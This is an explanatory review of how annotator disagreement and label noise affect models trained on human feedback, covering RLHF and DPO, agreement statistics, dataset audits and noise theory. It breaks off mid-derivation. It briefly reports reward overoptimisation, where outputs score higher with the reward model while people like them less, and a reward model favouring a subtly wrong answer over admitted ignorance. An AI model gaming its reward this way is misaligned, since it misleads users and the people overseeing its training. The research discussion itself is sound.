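# How annotator disagreement affects the quality of models trained on human feedback

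## How human judgements become training data

Developers of chatbots and translation systems often finish a model's training by asking people, called annotators, to judge its outputs. Annotators either score a single output (a rating) or pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt (a comparison). The developers then adjust the model to produce outputs more like the ones annotators liked. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the annotators' judgements, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

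Annotator disagreement includes two cases: two people comparing the same pair of answers often prefer different ones, and one person who sees the pair again two weeks later may choose differently. Disagreement affects the finished model because training treats every judgement as evidence about a single quantity, how good the output is, and some of that evidence conflicts. Researchers first studied the consequences closely in machine translation, and most recent work concerns chatbots. Judgements are collected and used to fine-tune models in much the same way in both fields.

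### A translated sentence

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked university students fluent in German and English to judge machine translations of TED talks. In one German sentence, the speaker tells a computer to pick the 10% of sequences that came closest to a specification. The English translation ended "take the 10 percent of the sequences that have come to my prescription". The students rated each translation from 5 (very good) to 1 (very bad), without a correct translation to compare it with. Sixteen students rated 800 translations, 200 of which appeared twice.

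Kreutzer and colleagues then reduced the scores to one number per translation. They first standardised the scores by subtracting each rater's own average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation (a measure of spread). A 3 from somebody who usually gives 2 can then count for as much as a 5 from somebody who usually gives 4. They averaged the standardised scores across raters and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. A translation that every rater found middling can end up with the same number as one that some rated highly and others poorly, so the final number does not show whether the raters agreed.

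Eight hundred sentences is far fewer than the millions normally used to train a translation model, so Kreutzer and colleagues trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts the human score from a source sentence and its translation. They trained it to minimise the average squared difference between its predictions and the human scores. To keep it from memorising such a small set, they drew roughly four-fifths of its training batches from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores. The translation model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, then generated five candidate translations for each source sentence. The reward model scored them, and each update made the translation model more likely to produce candidates that scored above a running average.

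### A chatbot answer

Chatbot developers mostly collect comparisons between answers. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes these as a very limited form of feedback next to demonstrations, corrections and comments. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MultiPref, a data set in which four annotators judged every pair of answers. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The annotators compared a 356-word answer listing factors to weigh with a 53-word reply that it depends on personal preference.

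Suppose three of four annotators prefer the shorter of two answers. The usual practice is to keep only the majority's choice, called a hard label, so a unanimous vote would leave the same record. A soft label would keep the share, 0.75, and Kreutzer and colleagues used shares of this kind when they trained on comparisons of translations. Some developers drop contested items altogether. Zhang and colleagues note that the public release of HelpSteer2, an Nvidia collection of rated answers, left out the examples with high disagreement.

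The next steps follow the pattern of InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several outputs per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), tuned the language model, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Ouyang and colleagues described the judgements behind this training as "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) still describes the standard pipeline as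 pooled comparisons, one reward model and a policy optimised against it.

### From choices to rewards

A comparison contains no score, so the reward model needs an assumption about how choices depend on quality. Developers usually take the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two outputs for the same prompt, and their rewards, $r_A$ and $r_B$, are numbers that rate how good each reply is. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $A$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the rewards. With no gap, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred. The output with the higher reward has a 73% chance when the gap is 1 and a 95% chance when it is 3. Training adjusts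 the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula can therefore represent disagreement, but not the reason for it, because it gives each answer a single reward shared by all annotators. If three of four annotators prefer the short necklace answer and training uses all four votes, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' rewards is about 1.1. That gap fits equally well whether every annotator wavers and picks the short answer three times out of four, or three-quarters of annotators always prefer it and the rest never do.

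Once the reward model is trained, the policy learns to raise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current and starting policies, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ. It is included because the reward model only approximates human judgement. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, describes the danger as overoptimisation, in which too much optimisation against the learned reward produces outputs that keep scoring better with the reward model while people stop liking them.

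Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any reward, the policy that does best under the penalised objective has a known form: the starting policy's probability for each output, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is that output's reward, and divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities. The constant is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels when the expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

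$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the data set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In each comparison, $y_w$ is the winning output and $y_l$ is the losing one. $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to output $y$ as a reply to the prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability under the frozen starting policy. So $g(y)$ is positive when training has made an output more probable and negative when training has made it less probable. $\beta$ is the same constant as before, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting policy. If the short necklace answer is labelled the winner, training raises its probability relative to that of the long one.

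Each update is larger the more the policy's implied rewards contradict the label, so a pair that the policy already orders as labelled changes little. This is sensible when the label is right, but it also means that an annotator who clicks the wrong button on an easy pair causes a large update in the wrong direction.

### Four reasons to disagree

Some researchers avoid the word "disagreement". *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" instead, because "disagreement" implies that the annotators' views cannot all be right, and often they can. Whether they can depends on why the annotators differ.

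The simplest source of disagreement is a mistake, where the annotator misreads, hurries or clicks the wrong option. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a likely case in PRISM, a data set of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The chatbot had repeated the user's prompt word for word, and one annotator rated this answer 1 on a 100-point scale on one occasion and 47 on another.

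Ratings also differ because people use the scale differently. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cite evidence that lenient scoring is associated with personality traits such as agreeableness. Two raters can rank every translation identically and still never give the same score. Standardising the scores removes much of this difference, and agreement between the Heidelberg raters rose when Kreutzer and colleagues did so. Comparisons avoid most of the problem because each annotator judges one output against another. The problem can return when annotators have to choose between "slightly better" and "significantly better", since people draw that line in different places.

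Some items are too close or too hard to judge. The translation raters complained of long sentences with few but essential errors, and of pairs in which both versions were similarly bad. Other items give annotators hardly anything to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues report that one annotator rated the same stock reply to "Hello", a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They call this a non-attitude, a term from survey research for an answer given because somebody asked, with no opinion behind it. In other cases, people have considerations to weigh but form their preference on the spot. For example, the same person can find a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model balanced one day and evasive the next.

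Lastly, people want different things. Some would prefer the 356-word answer on necklaces to the 53-word one, however carefully they read both. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this from a case that looks the same in the data, in which one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each applies that reading faithfully. These two annotators may have the same values. Clearer instructions might resolve their disagreement but would not resolve a real difference in taste.

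Showing annotators the same item twice reveals some causes of disagreement. Slips and hard items tend to produce changed answers, but a harsh rater is harsh both times, and a rater who wants short answers will usually still want them a week later. Consistent with the point about harshness, standardising the scores in the Heidelberg data did not change each rater's agreement with their own earlier scores. Changes in a rater's standards, a problem that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as annotator drift, show up only if they happen between the two sittings. The repeat must also come late enough that raters do not answer from memory. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a typical current design, in which annotators see a pair again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order.

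*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme for diagnosing why annotators disagree. If people contradict each other but not themselves, they probably hold different and perhaps equally valid views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is careless. To test the scheme, the researchers had 16 annotators label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Two researchers then classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications did not correspond to the pattern of agreement. This result is hard to interpret because, on one of the tasks, the two researchers agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. Even so, a single repeated item is not enough to identify the cause of a disagreement, because a changed answer could come from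 either a slip or a hard item.

### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of agreement between two annotators is percentage agreement, the share of items they label the same way. Its weakness is that it also counts agreement by chance. In the invented example below, two annotators each choose the longer (L) or shorter (S) answer in ten pairs.

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
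|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | L | S | L | L | S | L | L | S | S | L |
| Annotator 2 | L | S | S | L | S | S | L | S | L | L |

They agree on seven of ten, so observed agreement $P_o$ is 0.7. Cohen's kappa sets this against the agreement that chance would produce if both kept their habits but chose blindly. Annotator 1 picks the longer answer 60% of the time and annotator 2 does so 50% of the time. By chance they would both pick the longer in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of cases and both pick the shorter in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, which makes an expected agreement $P_e$ of 0.5. Then

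$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e} = \frac{0.7-0.5}{1-0.5} = 0.4$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The two annotators have covered 40% of the distance between them.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It divides the annotators' actual rate of disagreement, $D_o$, by the rate that chance would produce, $D_e$, and subtracts the result from 1, so $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. In the table, $D_o$ is 0.3. $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn at random without replacement from all twenty (eleven L, nine S) differ, which is 0.52, so alpha is 0.42. For two annotators with complete data, alpha and kappa are close but not identical, because alpha pools the two annotators' label frequencies and kappa keeps them separate. James (2026) treats the two measures as equivalent in this case in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. Alpha's advantage is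 that it works with any number of annotators, allows missing labels, and can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

Now suppose that both annotators choose the longer answer in nine of ten comparisons, but their single exceptions fall on different pairs. They agree on eight of the ten, more than in the previous example. But chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is −0.11. The 80% agreement shows that both usually prefer longer answers, but it is not evidence that they can tell when the shorter answer is better, which may be what a developer most needs to learn.

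Kappa is also unreliable here because it depends heavily on one or two rare labels. If the two exceptions had fallen on the same pair, it would have risen to 1. James recommends reporting confidence intervals and describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which is more stable when one label dominates. For comparisons, kappa also depends on how the choices are labelled. Recording the same clicks as "left" and "right", with the longer answer on a random side, lowers chance agreement to about 0.5. The same 80% agreement then gives a kappa of around 0.6, but the labels no longer show the annotators' shared preference for longer answers.

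These measures also don't show whether the annotators are right. *Bridging the Gap* notes that annotators can all agree on a judgement and all be wrong. Low agreement might come from carelessness that averages out over thousands of comparisons, or from differences in taste that more data won't remove. Developers need to know which kinds of disagreement make the trained model worse, by how much, and what can be done about them.

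## How often annotators disagree, and why

In most published measurements, two people who compare the same pair of model outputs agree between 60% and 80% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. The possible reasons for disagreement depend on who the two people are. Two annotators may disagree because of carelessness or taste. An annotator and a researcher may also disagree because the instructions did not fully convey what the researcher had in mind.

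### Early figures

Agreement was low in OpenAI's first experiments with human feedback on language models, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Annotators picked the best of four outputs, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of choices, but with the hired annotators on only 38% when judging text for its sentiment and 46% when judging summaries of Reddit posts. Corrected for chance, these rates are about 0.47, 0.17 and 0.28.

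Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote that this mismatch had led the model to produce summaries that annotators thought good and researchers thought fairly poor. To avoid a repeat, they gave annotators detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions, and fired the weakest. The annotators now compared two summaries at a time. They agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time, excluding comparisons where either person had no preference, and with each other 72% of the time.

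The researchers did not agree much more often among themselves. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where the same model had written both summaries, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, where a model's summary was compared with a person's. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion seems to have settled most of their differences, which suggests that someone had overlooked a detail or read the task differently, although people also go along with colleagues.

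Stiennon and colleagues also found that taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If annotators and researchers each picked the better summary 83% of the time, independently of one another, any two of them would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three annotators would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. Voting therefore helped about as much as it would if all disagreement came from independent mistakes, but differences in taste scattered at random among the annotators would give the same result.

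Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. These annotators had passed a screening test that favoured people who agreed with the researchers. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without the test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so screening evidently did not produce a more uniform group. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports a soft cut-off at 75% agreement and describes InstructGPT's annotators as an extension of the designers' judgement. On this view, a label the designers would reject is an error, even if the annotator sincerely prefers the answer.

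In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic gave its crowd workers more freedom, largely letting them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It chose them for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement. When Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 of the same examples, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. They suspected the sample was poor, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Even so, the largest reward model, trained to predict the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Training on many people's choices may have averaged out some of their individual mistakes, but Anthropic had also pretrained the model on other preference data, which may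 explain the result too.

### Current data sets

Most of these early comparisons had only one annotator each, so researchers could measure agreement only on small shared samples. Newer collections have several judgements for every item. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair was judged by two crowd workers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject, all drawn from a pool of 227. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Nvidia first published only the average scores but has since released the individual ones, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes.

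Zhang and colleagues call a pair "diverging" if its annotators disagree about which answer is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs are diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, weighted to count large differences more than small ones, is 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

Much of the reason these figures look worse than the 73% from 2020 is that agreement was counted differently. With more annotators, it is more likely that someone will dissent. If each annotator independently picked the better answer 84% of the time, two would agree on 73% of pairs, but four would be unanimous on only half. Ties also contribute to the difference, because they make up 26% of the judgements in MultiPref (excluding the longest texts), whereas the researcher-annotator figures from 2020 omit them.

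Agreement also depends on what annotators have to judge. The students who labelled *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, agreed 86% of the time on which answer was less harmful but 70% of the time on which was more helpful. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for a single overall preference. When asked about the two qualities separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the disagreement over the single question therefore came from how people weighed helpfulness against safety, but most of it remained when they judged each separately.

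### What the contested answers have in common

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each data set and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 more pairs from each set, with an inter-rater kappa just under 0.6. The shares of pairs with each cause add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | Example of a contested pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
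|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes a server and the other shows its command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | The long and short answers about necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list against headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
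| Style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | One answer rejects physical discipline for pets and the other lists acceptable kinds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | One answer calls a garbled sum impossible and the other attempts it | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | One answer helps design a game about overthrowing the US government and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
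| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, broken outputs and other errors | Two wrong algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Annotators are known to prefer longer answers on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often differ about how much detail they want. Disagreement over safety and refusal style appears only in MultiPref. The researchers conclude that individual preferences, or different readings of an unclear request, influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that annotator error explains far fewer.

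The table is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. The "errors" in its last row are mistakes in the models' answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The table has no row for annotators who misread the question or clicked the wrong button. The researchers used existing annotations and did not ask the annotators to judge again, so they could see how two answers differed but not whether that difference decided the vote. If one answer is much longer than the other, a careless click can look like a preference about length. The researchers also coded only contested pairs. Answers that everybody ranks the same way often differ in length and format too, and unless we know how often, it is hard to say how much these features contribute to disagreement.

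### Asking the same question in another way

An experiment can separate the causes better because it can change one condition and hold the others fixed. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 items from Anthropic's data in two formats. In one, the students rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers together, picked the better one or neither, and said how large the difference was. Each item went to two students, who judged it in both formats.

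Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, although many developers prefer comparisons because they expect them to be. Weighted kappa between the two students was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. The format did affect which items drew large disagreements. About 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons did, but the overlap between the two sets of items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that few items are ambiguous in themselves, and that disagreement depends more on task design.

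Annotator error may be a simpler explanation for the low overlap. With only two annotators per item, one mistake is enough to make a clear item look contested, and the same mistake is unlikely to recur on that item. The experiment did not repeat the ratings in the same format, so it does not show how much overlap to expect when nothing changes. Items flagged at random at these rates would overlap by only a little over 0.1, so some items do seem to be harder than others in both formats.

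The same student's rating and comparison agreed for 60% of items, counting "no preference" as a verdict. For 12% of items, the student rated one answer higher but picked the other in the comparison. For the remaining items, the student had a preference in one format and none in the other.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of answers and found that the two formats disagreed in about 59% of cases. In 45% of cases, one format favoured an answer and the other produced a tie. In 14%, the two formats favoured opposite answers, which is about a third of the cases where neither produced a tie. These reversals were more common when the ratings were close together.

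One group of 13 crowd workers gave the ratings and a different group of 13 gave the comparisons, so the 59% reflects both the effect of the format and ordinary disagreement between people. That disagreement was large, since one worker's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting it as half a match when only one side chose a tie. The Birmingham students, who gave both ratings and comparisons themselves, were more consistent across formats.

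Whether people rate answers or compare them can still change which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on comparisons from GPT-3.5, then used each to choose the best of 64 answers from the same language model. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the model trained on ratings did slightly better, with a gain of 5 points against 4.3.

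### Checking the labels with other models

Re-annotation is expensive, so some researchers use models to look for bad labels. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues used eight reward models that had scored well on RewardBench, a public test of such models. For each comparison in Anthropic's data, they counted how many of the eight gave the crowd worker's chosen answer the higher score. All eight did on 37.1% of comparisons, and four to seven did on another 37.2%. At most three did on 25.8%, including 7.1% on which none did.

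Some labels that all eight models rejected are plainly wrong. In one case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the worker preferred a suggestion to ask the dog what it needed over one to buy a bed and toys. To measure how common such cases were, three new annotators judged 40 comparisons from each of the four groups, with the option to call both responses good or both bad. The more models had supported the original label, the more often the new annotators agreed with it.

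Yeh and colleagues then looked for the reasons behind three kinds of doubtful label:

- Where all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label, 64% of cases were clear mistakes by the original worker.
- Where the new annotators called both answers bad, the usual reasons were harmful advice in both (39%) or irrelevant or false content in both (36%). Another 25% came down to different criteria.
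- Where the new annotators disagreed with one another, only 2% of cases were mistakes. The main reasons were different thresholds for how serious a flaw had to be (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions that depended on personal taste, such as where to travel (28%).

The headline figure of over 25% is therefore not an error rate. The group in which clear mistakes dominated makes up 7.1% of the data, so even if 64% of that whole group were mistakes, they would be under 5% of all labels. The other groups will also contain mistakes, but the audit does not show how many.

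A committee of reward models can't serve as the truth either. Its members disagreed on 56% of the comparisons, and a reward model has to score one answer above the other even when both are bad. Adding members would not help if they had learned the same mistake. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a possible example, in which Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred a detailed, subtly wrong account of US presidential elections to an honest admission of ignorance. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their models may differ from real human preferences.

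A model can still be a good guide to average opinion. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed how well chatbot answers supported people's control over their own decisions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.320 between one worker and the average of the others, and 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 model and the average worker. A model can therefore help find labels that most people would reject, but it can't help decide whether the minority had a good reason for choosing them.

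Estimates by software vary even more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels likely to be wrong, on five public data sets.

| Data set | Source of labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
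| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Much of the gap between the data sets in the table may come from the method, so the table should not be read as a ranking of annotators. The two data sets with very high estimates consist of comparisons, while the other three supply scores or severity levels for single answers. Anthropic described about 162,000 comparisons, and the table has almost exactly twice as many samples, so the program probably examined each answer separately, just as Pan and colleagues train their reward models on single answers. But an answer can lose to an excellent rival while a worse answer elsewhere beats a terrible one, so correct comparison labels look inconsistent when answers are examined one at a time.

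### Error, information or no opinion

Majority voting and filtering are appropriate if most annotator disagreement is error, but they discard useful data if most of it reflects differences in what people want. Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that the cause of disagreement depends on the task. They adopt a scale that starts with facts anyone can check, such as how often a name appears in a document. If two annotators give different counts, at least one has made a mistake. The middle of the scale covers patterns that instructions can define but that leave some borderline cases, such as the contents of a blurred photograph. The far end covers judgements that draw on people's own experience and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist, which may have no single correct label.

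Forcing annotators to agree on subjective tasks can make the data worse. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a university team that refined its definition of television violence until its annotators agreed closely. The definition put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Kraus and Kroll still argue against keeping every dissenting label, because annotators also make mistakes on subjective tasks.

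Chatbot comparisons can fall anywhere on this scale, and a single pair can fall at more than one point, since one answer may be more accurate and the other easier to read. That helps explain why Yeh and colleagues found so many mistakes and Zhang and colleagues found so many differences in taste. Both findings can be right because the studies examined different cases. Yeh and colleagues found the mistakes mainly among labels that eight models had unanimously rejected, while Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs that had divided several annotators, which can happen without anyone making a clear mistake.

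An experiment with InstructGPT gives some idea of how much stable differences between annotators matter. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. This small drop suggests that the groups' preferences were not very different. But the annotators were about 40 contractors following the same instructions, and each group contained several people, so the experiment would not show differences within a group. A wider public might well differ more.

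Researchers who see disagreement as information object mainly that pooling labels hides it. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority votes favour one answer about as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree. *Hidden Consensus* adds that even methods designed for diverse preferences can fail if they ultimately select one of several acceptable answers as the target.

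Ghafouri and colleagues question both camps' assumption that each label expresses a preference. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. If annotators do the same, there is no true preference to recover by majority vote and no minority view to preserve.

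The same annotator sometimes rates nearly identical material very differently, as two datasets with 100-point scales show. Among 683 cases in PRISM in which one person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20%. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 17% of ratings for differently worded versions of the same request were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to another wording of it.

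Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which two identical exchanges received different ratings. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to misreading or similar problems, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. Because these cases were few and already known to be inconsistent, they cannot show how many labels in the whole collection express no opinion. The classification also depends on the topic. Unstable ratings of a routine greeting count as having no opinion, while equally unstable ratings on a controversial topic usually count as preferences formed on the spot.

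The finding most directly relevant to training is that the less consistent half of the annotators in PluriHarms rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency does not simply average out, though the scale may explain part of the pattern. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and one who answers at random will pull a high average towards the middle. Either way, the average would be biased, but the consistent annotators would not necessarily have better judgement.

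Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the topic and wording. They accept that people may have firmer preferences when choosing between two concrete answers, especially when one is clearly better, than when rating harm on a 100-point scale. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting the unstable answers would produce a better reward model.

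## What statistical theory predicts

Inconsistent judgements do less harm to a model when their errors cancel out. More ratings bring an answer's average closer to the right score if raters score it too high as often as too low, but if they all overrate long answers, the average for those answers stays too high however many raters there are. When raters compare answers instead of scoring them, even purely random errors change the rewards that a model learns.

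### Noise in ratings

Suppose a model answers a prompt $K$ times and a rater scores each answer. REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement-learning method, then estimates how to change the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat r_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k)$$

Here $\hat r_k$ is the score of the $k$th answer, $y_k$, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k)$ is the direction that makes this answer more probable. The higher the score, the further the update moves the model in that direction.

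Suppose each score equals the answer's true quality plus an error $\eta_k$ that averages zero for every answer. The errors add terms of the form $\eta_k\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k)$, which also average zero, so the expected gradient is the same as with perfect raters. The gradient's variance grows by $\sigma_\eta^2/K$ times the average squared length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, where $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the variance of the errors. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for tasks with many steps.

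For example, suppose a model gives a short or a long answer with equal probability. The short answer is worth 0.6 and the long one 0.5, and $\theta$ is the log-odds of giving the long one. The true gradient is −0.025, which slightly favours short answers. If the method first subtracts the average reward, 0.55, from every score, each rating from a perfect rater gives a gradient estimate of exactly −0.025. If rating errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimates still average −0.025 but have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the errors are also normally distributed, a single rating moves the model in the right direction 57% of the time. Averaging over 3,600 rated answers reduces the standard deviation to 0.0025, a tenth of the gradient's size.

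If raters instead add 0.2 to every long answer, the expected gradient becomes +0.025. The model learns to give long answers, and collecting more ratings will not correct this. Timor and colleagues show that, in general, the expected gradient equals the true gradient plus the gradient of the average bias.

A bias that is the same for every answer does not change the expected gradient, because its effects cancel out across answers. Weaver (2013) uses this fact in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* to reduce variance by subtracting a constant from every reward, much as the Heidelberg translation experiment did with its running average. A uniformly lenient rater is therefore harmless, unless that rater happens to judge most of the long answers, in which case the leniency biases the model towards length.

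The result for zero-mean noise assumes that each rating has an independent error, but most developers do not collect a new human rating for every answer. They use a reward model, which gives the same answer the same score every time. Any rating errors that the reward model has learned therefore behave like a bias when the policy trains on its scores. Generating more answers doesn't average these errors out, although collecting more human ratings for the reward model might.

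Noise also cannot have zero mean when raters can only mark an answer right or wrong, because a mistake about a right answer can only lower its score. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case. If raters accept wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and reject right ones at rate $\rho^-$, the gap in average score between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. If both rates are 10%, the gap is 0.8.

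El Mansouri and colleagues study group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores for the same prompt. Raters' errors change that standard deviation, so how much they weaken the training signal depends on how often the model gets the prompt right. If raters mark 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right, 80% of the signal remains on a prompt that the model gets right half the time, but only about 62% on one that it gets right 90% of the time. They prove that a policy penalized for moving away from its starting point still improves on it, as long as right answers still receive higher scores on average than wrong ones. But no matter how long training lasts, the policy settles at a lower success rate than it would with correct scores.

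### Flipped comparisons

The simplest model of error in comparisons is a random flip. An annotator who would choose output A with probability $p$ has the recorded label reversed with probability $e$, whatever the pair. A then wins either because the annotator chose it and no flip occurred, or because the annotator chose B and a flip did occur:

$$\tilde p=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=(1-2e)\,p+e$$

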